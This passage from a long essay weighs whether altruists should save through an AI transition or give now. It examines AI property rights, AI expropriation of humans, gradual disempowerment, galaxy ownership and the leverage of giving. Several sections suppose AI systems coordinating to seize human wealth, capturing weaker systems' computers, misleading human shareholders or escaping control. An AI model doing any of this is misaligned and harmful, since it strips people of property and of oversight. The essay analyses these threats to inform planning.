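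Filan objected that anyone who can train an AI to give away its wages can presumably also train it not to rob people, in which case its property rights add little safety. Assadi largely agrees about the first such systems, which he expects to be easy to align. But he wants property rights for later generations, whose aims may drift as AI systems build and copy their successors.

Giving AI systems property rights also carries risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears corporations with no humans in them that lobby politicians and sue people in court. AI systems could be allowed to own property and sue without also getting the vote or free speech, since corporations in many places have the former rights without having all of the latter, but money can influence politics without a vote. Zvi sees a problem for savers either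 way. He argues that without property rights, AI systems can hardly transact and the legal system may stop working, while with them, AI systems eventually own nearly all the capital.

### Could AI systems exclude only the humans?

Alaskans work, pay taxes and resemble other Americans, while retired humans in an AI economy would do none of these things. Filan's main objection is that AI systems could therefore take property only from those who produce nothing, which would give productive AIs no reason to worry about their own. Zvi expects something like this if humans lose their wealth more slowly than the AI systems want. He thinks the systems might then act together against human owners while respecting one another's claims, as has often happened to groups that had wealth but no power.

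Assadi replies that today's useful AI will become obsolete when a better one arrives, and will then own savings and produce nothing, like the humans. An AI that expects this has reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing those who produce nothing. Filan accepts that this argument works while AI keeps improving, but asks about a time when the best systems can no longer become obsolete. Suppose they do 60% of the work, weaker systems do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might strike or demand higher pay if the strong ones robbed the humans. Filan points out that the strong ones could respond by taking the weaker systems' computers to run copies of themselves, an incentive that human conquerors never had.

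A medieval case supports both of them. In 1306 Philip IV of France, who was short of money, expelled the country's Jews and took their property. In 1307 he arrested the Knights Templar, a rich religious order to which he owed money, and took control of their estates. The Templars were next, as Assadi's logic implies, but they had not defended the Jews. The nobles whom the king needed for his armies largely kept their land.

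People's treatment of animals is a harder test because the gap in ability is large. Humans could spare pigs in the hope of setting an example for future AI, but almost nobody does. Assadi answers that pigs don't observe any rule against violence, so there is no shared rule to extend to them. He adds that most people have never thought about future AI, whereas AI systems will certainly think about their successors. He also argues that people fail to trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can, and that someone who understands simple trade can live safely beside organisations far beyond their comprehension. His example is that Amazon doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach. One weakness of this example is that courts and police, which Amazon didn't design, protect the ice cream seller.

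Expropriation might also start with a few systems and spread. Filan suggests that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of trying to seize property, and that once one has done so, the others have less reason to hold back. If a hundred systems act independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 39%. Assadi thinks the others might police the offender to protect their own property, but concedes that a chain reaction is possible.

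Assadi argues from history that conquerors rarely take everything. Aztec royalty joined the Spanish nobility, some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and grazing horses on their fields but decided to tax them instead. The clearest exception is Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed a people who had been cut off for about 10,000 years and had no authorities to negotiate with. Assadi thinks humans can avoid that fate if AI systems develop within human law instead of encountering it suddenly from outside.

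This history offers more reassurance about people's survival than about their savings. One of Assadi's examples of a rational policy is Thomas Jefferson's plan for American Indians to learn modern farming, keep perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest in sales that Assadi calls semi-coerced. Assadi considers the plan better for both sides than Andrew Jackson's later removals, which taught other tribes not to trust American treaties, but he doesn't defend it as just. An owner left with a tenth of their property has p = 0.1. An AI population that took 90% of human wealth and kept its word about the rest could reassure its own members while still ruining every foundation in the world.

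All of this reasoning assumes many AI systems that can't act as one. Assadi agrees that a single system that could do everything for itself would have no reason to respect anyone's property. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by better software at 5–10%. Such an explosion requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the software's efficiency, and he thinks it is about as likely as not that this has been happening in recent years. His estimate for an explosion is lower because the supply of chips and outside data would hardly grow during one. He wrote this around the start of 2026, and the AI Futures Project's shorter timelines from that November make his range look low. But AI that can do research might not set off an explosion, and an explosion might not leave just one system in charge.

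If separate AI systems cooperated perfectly, the effect would be the same as if there were only one. Assadi doubts that they would, because even rational parties fail to agree when they hold private information or can't bind their future selves. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a bargain, but one side could hide a flaw in it. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to quarrel sometimes, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could agree on one simple proposal that would benefit them all at humans' expense.

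### Losing ground while the law holds

Human owners could also become unimportant without any seizure. Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of the world's capital and humans own the other 99%. AI systems earn 30% a year and humans 20%, everyone reinvests everything, and nobody breaks a law. Each year the ratio of AI holdings to human holdings rises by a factor of 1.30/1.20, or about 1.083. It has to rise 99-fold for the two to be equal, which takes

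ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30/1.20) ≈ 57 years.

The AI share of world capital is 2.2% after ten years, 10% after thirty and 97% after a hundred. Humans never become poorer in this example, and when the AI share reaches half, their holdings are about 33,000 times what they were at the start. World capital would by then have grown more than 60,000-fold, which may well be more than the Earth can hold, so the example is more useful for showing the rate of dilution than for forecasting a particular year.

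The result depends mostly on the gap between the two returns and very little on how high both of them are.

| Change to the example | Years until AI systems own half |
|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| AI systems start with 10% | 27 |
| Humans also spend 5% of their holdings each year | 37 |
| AI systems earn 40% | 30 |
| Humans earn 28% | 296 |
| Everyone's capital earns the same, but AI systems save wages equal to a tenth of output | 41 |

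The last row assumes total growth of 20% a year, with a tenth of that growth paid to AI systems as wages and the rest shared among owners in proportion to their holdings. AI systems then catch up without investing any better than humans do, which shows the effect Assadi's right to wages would have over time. He accepts this outcome and expects AI systems to own most property eventually, whatever the law says, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. He thinks this leaves them no reason to fight a war against humans.

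A gap of ten points needs some explanation, because humans could hire AI systems to invest for them. If an adviser were as good as the AI's own and charged two points a year, the 28% row would apply, and dilution would take centuries. The gap would be large if human owners were slow to approve decisions, if AI founders kept the best investments private, or if the advisers served somebody else. Even in the original example, a donor with a ten-year horizon would lose about 1% of their relative position, which matters far less than the risk of a seizure.

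General laws could do the same thing faster. Suppose a legislature that depends on AI money introduces a yearly tax of 25% on all capital, with no exceptions, and spends the proceeds on things that AI systems use. After the tax, AI holdings still grow by 5% a year and double in about fourteen years, while human holdings shrink by 5% a year and halve in about the same time. It would be hard to call this a violation of property rights, and an AI would have reason to fear losing its own wealth this way only if it was falling behind too.

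### When ownership becomes nominal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, much of the pressure to serve human interests disappears. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, because companies replace staff and ministries automate decisions for ordinary reasons. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need people can pay to influence states that no longer need people either.

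Beren thinks humans might lose practical control of companies well before they lost majority ownership. Shareholders already have little control over the firms they own, Beren argues. Managers know the business and attend to it every day, while a shareholder in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them and can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would know more, work faster and coordinate better with each other, in industries that human investors barely understood.

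A foundation might own shares in an AI-run company that has paid no dividend for five years. The company's managers say reinvestment is more profitable. The trustees can't judge this claim, so they ask their own AI adviser, which may be made by the same company or trained on the same data. The adviser may be honest and the reinvestment wise, but the trustees have no way to tell, and the longer this continues, the closer their ownership comes to being only a record.

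In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), the software engineer Fernando Borretti argues that the owners' position is hopeless even if the machines obey. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work more cheaply than people, and pictures a pyramid with AI systems and robots at the base, the state at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders between them. Unlike the old aristocracy, which supplied officers and officials, these shareholders would do nothing that the economy or the state required, so in a serious war the state would take their factories. The AI running an arms company would keep making missiles under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

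This is the reverse of the Russian case that Assadi relies on. Seizing property was ruinous in 1918 because peasants and managers responded to it. Borretti argues that obedient machines would not respond, so expropriation would lose its main drawback. Assadi assumes AI systems that own things and worry about losing them, while Borretti assumes ones that own nothing and work just as hard for a new master. If both are right, machines that own property might restrain a state that wanted to seize human wealth, but also slowly accumulate more wealth than the humans have.

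Borretti expects human officials to be displaced, as owners would be. Officials sleep, know far less than the machines and slow every decision, so in a conflict the states that remove them would tend to win. *Against the permanent underclass* raises a related doubt about hopes of joining a permanent elite, since the elite would depend on others to protect private property and keep the data centres running.

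Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks predictions of this kind depend on too many assumptions at once. In a remark that Zvi quotes, he likens the error to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than its parts. Borretti's story has at least four steps: machines do all the work, owners lose their influence over the state, the state takes their property, and the state hands itself over to machines. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 24% chance. But savers would lose everything by the third step, and the chance of getting that far would be 34%.

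The story passes quickly over law and democracy. Voters can require a human to approve certain decisions, bar AI systems from owning companies, or make managers liable for hiding information from shareholders. Beren, who is not optimistic about human control, suggests some rules like these and expects human political power to last longer than human economic power. Borretti argues that countries that kept such rules would lose to countries that didn't. This is plausible in a war between states with similar resources, but much less so if one country or alliance is far ahead, or if rivals can verify that they are all keeping the rules. Borretti says little about either possibility.

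### Whether the machines do what their owners intend

These disagreements depend largely on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One hopeful reader, commenting on Beren's essay, argues that if alignment works and costs little, an investor's AI manager would be as capable as any independent AI and would act only in the investor's interest. The reader compares this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the complete loyalty of the same share of the industrialists and workers. Under those conditions, the gap in returns would nearly close, and humans would probably keep most of the capital as long as nobody used force.

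However, loyal AI systems could still be used to take property by force, because they would also obey an order to confiscate it. The security of property would then depend on the people who give the orders, including governments and plotters who might want other people's wealth. Borretti also doubts that an AI far more intelligent than humans would stay obedient. He thinks it would come to see its duties to humans as a compulsion to cure itself of, but this assumes that it would have truer wishes underneath the ones training gave it.

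If alignment failed, shared law would be the main protection left. It would need the conditions that Hanson and Assadi describe, in which many systems of differing ability are used to the same courts and none can win alone. In the interview with Filan, Assadi put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if governments adopted his proposal and perhaps twice that if they did not. These are rough personal guesses, and they exclude lesser losses. Assadi expects some people to keep losing property to wars and revolutions in a future shared with AI.

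Small shareholders also face a problem that alignment would not solve. The AI systems that run a large company would most likely take instructions from its managers, as employees do now, and the managers may want different things from the shareholders. A charity could have a perfectly loyal AI run its own fund and still own shares in companies whose AI systems follow someone else's instructions.

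## What could surviving wealth still buy for an altruist?

If governments and AI systems honour the saver's claim and the saver's share of world wealth holds up, the saver's prospects depend on b in the formula V = p × s × b, the good done per unit of share. If money bought nothing that anyone wanted, b would be zero. Elon Musk told The Economist in summer 2026 that money won't matter by 2036. According to *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he reasons that people want money only for goods and services, and that robots and AI will produce more of both than anyone could consume. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

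*Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson 2026) quotes a reply from Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University, who argues, like Rudolf, that AI will not end scarcity. Robots may build millions of homes but can't add land to central Stockholm. Energy, minerals, and people's time and attention are also limited. Not everyone can have a beachfront plot or a Van Gogh. Status is scarce too, since only a few people can be at the top of anything. Musk himself has talked of a "universal high income" paid by governments, which would make little sense if money had stopped mattering.

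Andersson's argument is stronger, at least wherever people still trade. But charities now spend much of their money on things that AI might make very cheap, such as medicine, food and teaching, and hardly any on things that would stay scarce, such as beachfront land. So money could keep most of its uses and still do little for an altruist. How much it does depends on whether a rich world would meet the altruist's aims anyway, or whether more land, energy and matter would always advance those aims.

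### Aims that fill up and aims that don't

A person who owns a planet gains little from a second one. Let c be someone's spending as a multiple of an ordinary income today. If the value of that spending is ln c, every doubling adds the same amount, 0.69, and an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who spends twice as much. If the value is 1 − 1/c, it stays below 1 however much the person spends. These two functions correspond to the interest-rate rules used earlier, r = 1% + g and r = 1% + 2g respectively. If the value is c, each additional planet adds as much value as the first.

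| Value of spending c | Gain from doubling an ordinary income | Gain from doubling 1,000 times that | Gain from doubling 1,000,000 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/c | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| ln c | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| c | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

An altruist who wants there to be as many good lives as possible values resources linearly, as in the last row, though few people value their own comforts that way. If one planet can support ten billion good lives, two can support twenty billion.

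For a charity that helps the poor, the logarithm of income is a better guide. Giving $1,000 to someone who lives on $1,000 a year adds ln 2, or 0.69. Giving it to someone who lives on $50,000 adds ln(51/50), or about 0.02, which is 1/35 as much. If the transition raised the poorest people's incomes from $1,000 to $50,000 a year, a foundation whose investments had grown tenfold would do less than a third of the good it could have done at the start. A donor with the linear aim would do ten times as much good, if the cost of supporting a good life stayed the same.

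Even altruists may not have linear aims. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026), MacAskill describes a "saturation view", on which variety has value in itself and each further copy of the same kind of life adds less. Someone who held that view would also eventually run short of good uses for galaxies, though only after using a great many.

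### Could money buy a galaxy?

Nearly all matter and energy is in space, so anyone who could always use more resources to further their aims will care who gets it. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Aschenbrenner had for years told people at San Francisco dinner parties that he was saving to buy galaxies. Such a plan works only if property rights from before the transition to advanced AI survive it and wealth can be turned into control of distant places.

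A saver with $1 million owns two billionths of the world's wealth today. If five billion galaxies are within reach and people divide them in proportion to wealth, with that share the saver would get ten galaxies, each with billions of stars.

Landymore's headline mocks Aschenbrenner for ignoring the speed of light. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so a buyer could never go there or learn what had become of it. A galaxy is therefore a poor purchase for personal use, but an altruist doesn't need to visit. The altruist would pay for the right to send machines there with certain instructions, and for everyone else's promise not to interfere.

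If nobody could enforce such promises, galaxies would go to whoever arrived first. Money would then help mainly by paying for faster probes, because a head start matters little over such distances. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave 25,000 years after one travelling at 98% and still reach Andromeda first.

Andromeda also has no owner who could sell it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. The relevant article doesn't mention private owners, but private title to land normally rests on a government that recognises it. According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), the treaty was aimed at national land grabs and doesn't forbid economic activity as such. The more recent Artemis Accords, which the United States promotes, endorse mining in space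 as long as it complies with the treaty. The blog's forecast is that companies on the Moon will develop sites first and get title later. That would favour whoever had rockets, and an ordinary saver's closest equivalent to a claim on space would be shares in a launch company.

Other arrangements are possible, since any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice. Al-Sibai describes Rebecca Lowe's proposal, in a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, to divide the Moon among countries, which would then rent or sell their parts. If governments auctioned galaxies, an altruist could buy them with savings. If governments instead gave every person an equal allotment, savings could buy galaxies only if people were allowed to sell. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a few buyers built up large stakes.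 People might also sell a galaxy they could never visit for very little, which would benefit a patient altruist. Legislators might ban such sales to avoid repeating what happened in Russia.

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that power, rather than shares, would determine who owns what. It compares shareholders to the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from the Spanish. It adds that even an AI that cared about all of humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took charge. Scott Alexander replied in the comments that companies now train AI to follow a written specification, not to pursue the good in general. If that kept working, he thinks much of the existing order could carry over, partly because the people in charge would already be rich and partly because nobody would have time to change it.

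Alexander's reply is a fair reason to expect share registers to survive. It is a much weaker reason to expect savers to have a claim on galaxies, because no existing rule settles who owns them. Somebody would have to write one, and could honour every existing share, bond and bank deposit while giving savers no special right to anything beyond the Earth.

### Would anyone need the saver's money?

Saved money does less good if other people's gifts have already paid for the best things. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that well-off people in Silicon Valley would be fine even if a few oligarchs ended up with everything. Because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the post says their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. The same blog's *Open Thread 415* explains that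 if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth keeps people who own nothing as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% is enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

These figures depend on very rich people staying generous to strangers through an unpredictable cultural upheaval, or on voters keeping enough power to tax them. In a comment on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reader argues that extreme inequality also reinforces itself, because the rich can buy laws that take more from everyone else. Other people's property, even a moon, would then be secure only until an oligarch wanted it.

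Current billionaires' giving is some evidence of how much future owners might give. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. If future owners did the same, they would reach Alexander's 1% within a few years.

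But 6% is far less than people would give if they soon ran out of things to want for themselves. Someone who got logarithmic utility from their own spending, and a millionth of a unit of utility from each dollar given to others, would spend $1 million on themselves and give away the rest, or 99.9% of a $1 billion fortune. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that selfish wants can grow with resources too. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

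A saver's share of total giving depends heavily on how much others give. In the earlier example, world wealth reached $10,000 trillion and one foundation had $10 billion. If that wealth yielded 10% a year and its owners gave away 6% of the yield, they would give $60 trillion a year, and the foundation's entire assets would equal about an hour and a half of everyone else's giving. If they gave only one dollar in 100,000 of the yield, the foundation could double total giving for a year by spending all its assets.

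Other people's generosity lowers b mainly for aims that can be fully met. Once somebody has cured a disease, more money for curing it achieves nothing. On the linear view, an extra planet of good lives is worth as much after a million others as it would be alone. A linear saver's gift therefore does just as much good when others give to the same cause, although it becomes a tiny part of the total.

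### Goods that many people want a little

A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty abroad, but that few want enough to fund alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own copies, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting separately, they all choose copies. If they all agreed to build civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, and so be 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

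Forethought works through a version with $100 trillion and ten billion people. Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is spending on the person's own comforts, y is spending on copies of themselves, and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
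| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

People acting separately each spend only $400 on comforts, because another dollar of comforts would add less than the 0.025 they get from a dollar of copies. A dollar that one person alone spends on the shared good would add almost nothing. If all ten billion people agree to contribute a dollar each, the shared good gets ten billion dollars, which adds 0.05 for each of them, twice what a dollar of copies adds. With fewer than five billion people, the agreement would not be worth joining.

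In this example, a saver's $10 billion would pay for all of the shared good if nobody cooperated and about a ten-thousandth of it if everyone did. The money might do more good by making cooperation more likely. A $10 million campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by one in a million would add $99 million to expected spending on the shared good.

An agreement would be hard to reach because everyone would rather let the others pay. One remedy is a contract that binds people only if all of them sign. But even if each person were 99.9999% likely to sign, a contract among a million people would succeed only about 37% of the time, and one among ten million almost never. If 90% of signatures were enough, hardly anyone's signature would decide the outcome, so people would again prefer not to sign. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax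 people for the shared goods they vote for.

Forethought also describes a stranger remedy, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason alike, one person's decision to fund shared goods is evidence that the others fund them too, so no one can expect to free ride. Even a lone ruler would then have a reason to contribute. The argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, and on the others being similar enough for one person's choice to be evidence of theirs.

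Even a successful agreement might disappoint an altruist. Forethought admits that people could agree on something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. It also notes that people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income, regardless of how much good it does. If that continues, they would not spend more on the shared good even if an agreement made it ten billion times cheaper.

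### Trading with people who want something else

People with different moral aims can help each other achieve them through exchange, which is called moral trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a collector who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. The collector has a tiny share of the world's wealth but can end up with most of the coins, because their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, most people might want a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the majority took the Milky Way and the small group took every other galaxy, both could get nearly all they wanted.

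Altruists who begin with rights to only 0.1% of everything could gain a great deal from such a bargain. If nobody else cared about distant galaxies, they could trade their share of the Milky Way for everyone else's share of those galaxies and end up with up to 1,000 times as many. The gain shrinks when others want the galaxies too. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims, about one in 100 of the people who always want more resources for their aims will have them. If all those people bid for galaxies, the altruists would get about 1% of them, ten times their original share.

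Groups gain little from trade when they want the same resources for different purposes. If two equal groups both want every galaxy, the best they can do is find one use that satisfies both, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. Even a perfect compromise would only double what each would get from an even split. Having similar aims doesn't help much. Two people who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

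The same readiness to bargain exposes altruists to threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an altruist pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A majority could also ban what a minority wanted to buy. Moral trade would therefore raise b substantially only under laws that enforced bargains, prevented extortion and protected unpopular projects.

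### Needs that could be greater than today's

Some people could need help more during the transition than they do now. In the June debate he hosted, Patel asked about a "messy middle", in which AI replaces many workers before it creates enough wealth to compensate them. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whose work companies automated between 1920 and 1940. Most found other jobs, but for lower pay. Imas thinks a slow loss like this could be among the worst cases politically, since governments act quickly only in an emergency. Trammell considers the messy middle possible but unlikely, because technology able to replace that many workers should also make the economy grow very fast.

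Even rapid growth might not reach people in countries that own few of the world's machines. For someone with no income, $1,000 would do as much good in a rich world as in a poor one, and more if prices had fallen. Alexander, who is otherwise optimistic, accepts that workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time for longer than their savings last.

Digital minds could become a much larger problem. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, but if they can, companies could copy them until they far outnumbered people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that designers could make such minds willing to serve and unable to complain. Much past moral progress came when mistreated people organised and spoke for themselves, which minds designed this way would not do. In the interview, MacAskill said he expects AI welfare to become a mainstream concern within five years, but that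 almost nobody takes it seriously now.

Helping them might be cheap. Suppose a digital worker uses $1 of computing a day and treating it well adds 1% to that cost. The foundation's $10 billion would then cover the extra cost for 2.7 billion workers for a year. Indifferent owners would have little reason to refuse, and the money would probably do more good here than in a cause that millions of newly rich people already supported. However, it would be hard to know what treating such a mind well means.

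New wealth also pays for new harms. There were no factory farms in 1900, but MacAskill and Moorhouse write that by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. An altruist who had saved money in 1900 to feed the hungry would have found by 2025 that hunger was much rarer, and that far more animals needed help than anyone in 1900 had reason to expect.

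## Should altruistic money be spent before, during or after the transition?

Altruists who save their money until after the transition cannot spend it on the transition, for example on research into keeping AI systems under control, better laws, or persuading AI companies to change their plans. Whether saving does more good depends on leverage, meaning how much one unit of money changes the outcome at a given time. If leverage is much higher before the transition than after it, savers could keep all their claims, multiply their money and still do less good than if they had given it away at the start.

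### Competing with everyone else's savings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made this argument in a comment on Rudolf's essay. He wrote that when people like him say money won't matter after AGI, they mean that saving now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, not that nobody will use money. The savings might not survive, because a central planner could replace markets, AI systems could escape control, or a war over AI could kill the saver. The people in charge might also redistribute wealth by some new standard, such as equality or favour with the leaders of the project that built the AI. Those leaders' AI servants would be everywhere in the economy, talking to everyone and judging them.

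Kokotajlo's other argument applies even if the savings survive. Extra money would soon add little to private comforts but would still be useful for altruistic aims. However, each altruist's savings would be a tiny share of the total, because most people and institutions will hold wealth through the transition without specially planning to. Kokotajlo puts that total at perhaps a hundred trillion dollars, and the money that people now spend to influence AI at billions. Someone who wants future minds to have certain rights, for instance, can lobby AI companies today to write those rights into the documents that guide how they train their systems.

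A donor with $1 million has a ten-thousandth of a $10 billion pool but only a hundred-millionth of a $100 trillion one, so the donor's share is 10,000 times as large in the smaller pool. That ratio overstates the advantage, because the larger pool might control more. Companies' commercial interests also steer AI and have far more money behind them, so $10 billion might change its direction only slightly. The owners of the $100 trillion might decide most of what happened afterwards.

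One reader doubted they had any control over AI development and preferred to invest in semiconductors. Kokotajlo replied that however little influence a person has now, they will have orders of magnitude less after AGI. Another reader suggested that savers can mostly ignore futures in which everyone dies soon, since no plan helps in them. That is reasonable advice about a pension, but a main reason for altruists to give now is to make those futures less likely.

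Rudolf agreed with most of this. He had not meant to recommend saving, and he thinks now is an unusually good time to shape the world through hard work, because current AI makes it easier to get things done and the world may soon become much harder to change. He called the claim about altruistic leverage complicated but "very correct at least for individuals and most orgs". He would advise people who don't work on AI to build up resources that are useful in many futures, prioritizing social connections over money. He also suspects that some people cite AI as a reason to take highly paid jobs in finance or at AI companies when they mainly want security and status.

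### Fifty to one

A commenter replying in the same thread tried to quantify the comparison, and first argued that altruists would face less competition. Less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic purposes, and only a minuscule part of that goes to improving the very long-term future. If this continues, altruists will be bidding against only part of the hundred trillion dollars. They could also trade with the many people who care mainly about their own surroundings, and their share of wealth would grow over time if they were more patient than other owners. The commenter guessed that these advantages would multiply an altruist's influence at least tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed the same gain for altruists who bargain over galaxies.

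Under the reply's assumptions, good investments and the risk of confiscation roughly cancel out, so a saver with $1 million still has two billionths of world wealth after the transition. This is p × s in the formula V = p × s × b. If b is 10, V is 20 billionths of the value of the whole future.

The reply then assumes that donors will give about $10 billion to AI safety before the main decisions become irreversible, and that another $10 billion would cut existential risk by one percentage point. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. A gift of $1 million is a ten-thousandth of $10 billion, so it cuts the risk by one millionth, or 1,000 billionths. On these figures, giving now does 50 times as much good as saving, although the commenter put the advantage at about 100 times.

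| Change to the example | Saving $1 million (billionths) | Giving $1 million now (billionths) | Which does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 | Giving, 50 to 1 |
| Others honour the claim only half the time | 10 | 1,000 | Giving, 100 to 1 |
| Altruists have no special advantage (b = 1) | 2 | 1,000 | Giving, 500 to 1 |
| The saver's share of world wealth grows fivefold | 100 | 1,000 | Giving, 10 to 1 |
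| $10 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | 20 | 100 | Giving, 5 to 1 |
| Fivefold share, and $10 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| $10 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 points | 20 | 10 | Saving, 2 to 1 |
| Trade multiplies influence 1,000 times (b = 1,000) | 2,000 | 1,000 | Saving, 2 to 1 |

A hundredfold return could raise the share fivefold, but giving would still be well ahead. The result depends more on how much safety spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Some gifts may do harm, for example by funding safety work that also makes AI more capable. If 60% of the money helped and 40% did equal harm per dollar, the net benefit would be a fifth as large, and the advantage would fall to 10 to 1.

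The assumption of $10 billion in total donations looks out of date because much more money is on the way. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, depends on two stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and other causes, so only part of this would go to AI. But if each additional dollar does less good than the last, the new money will weaken the case for giving now.

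If every doubling of total safety spending cuts existential risk by one percentage point, as the reply assumes for the step from $10 billion to $20 billion, an extra $1 million cuts the risk by about 1.4 millionths when others have given $10 billion, 0.36 millionths when they have given $40 billion and 0.036 millionths when they have given $400 billion. The advantage of giving over saving is 72 to 1 in the first case, 18 to 1 in the second and less than 2 to 1 in the third. In this model, the two are equal when total spending reaches about $720 billion, which is more than all the charitable wealth now in OpenAI and Anthropic shares. Giving would therefore still do more than saving after a great deal of new money arrived, as long as the one-point assumption is roughly right.

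### MacAskill's case for waiting

Kokotajlo's argument is about money that people save until after AGI. In the July 2026 episode, according to Forethought's summary, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill had also shared a draft with a few people, which suggested that a large donor might want to spend about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The draft is not among the articles listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page.

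High returns are not the only reason to wait. Organisations find it hard to grow quickly because good staff are scarce and new people need training and supervision. A charity with 20 employees that doubled its staff every year would take more than six years to reach 2,000. The nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reports. A donor who wanted to give away $1 billion would need to find nearly 28 projects of that size. If AI could fully substitute for human staff, the donor could pay for computing and have thousands of extra workers almost at once.

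Thinking work would also become cheap while many other things stayed expensive, and MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions. If a donor's money grew tenfold and the price of an hour of research fell to a hundredth of its earlier level, the original donation would buy 1,000 times as many hours. MacAskill and Davidson would direct some of this labour to fields that make the transition safer, including defence against biological weapons, information security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside AI systems. They would also fund neglected subjects that need little except thought, such as population ethics and how to combine many people's preferences into one choice. They call this "differential intellectual development".

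Some of the bargains might involve sharing the benefits of AI. MacAskill and Davidson discuss what it would take to avoid a world in which only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. If the advice were cheap to provide, a donor could perhaps give it to many people. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October episode with MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor, returns to the value of buying AI labour during the explosion and considers how donors might spend money after superintelligence arrives.

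If money grows tenfold and there is a 20% chance of losing it all, waiting is better unless a dollar spent today does more than eight times as much good as one spent later. MacAskill still sees good opportunities to give now, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thinks the best spending will often be on things that let donors give more, and more effectively, when the explosion comes. Such preparation might include the steps recommended in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, as summarised in Forethought's *Our research*: collecting the data that useful AI tools would need, making the tools easier to adopt, and securing computing power to develop them.

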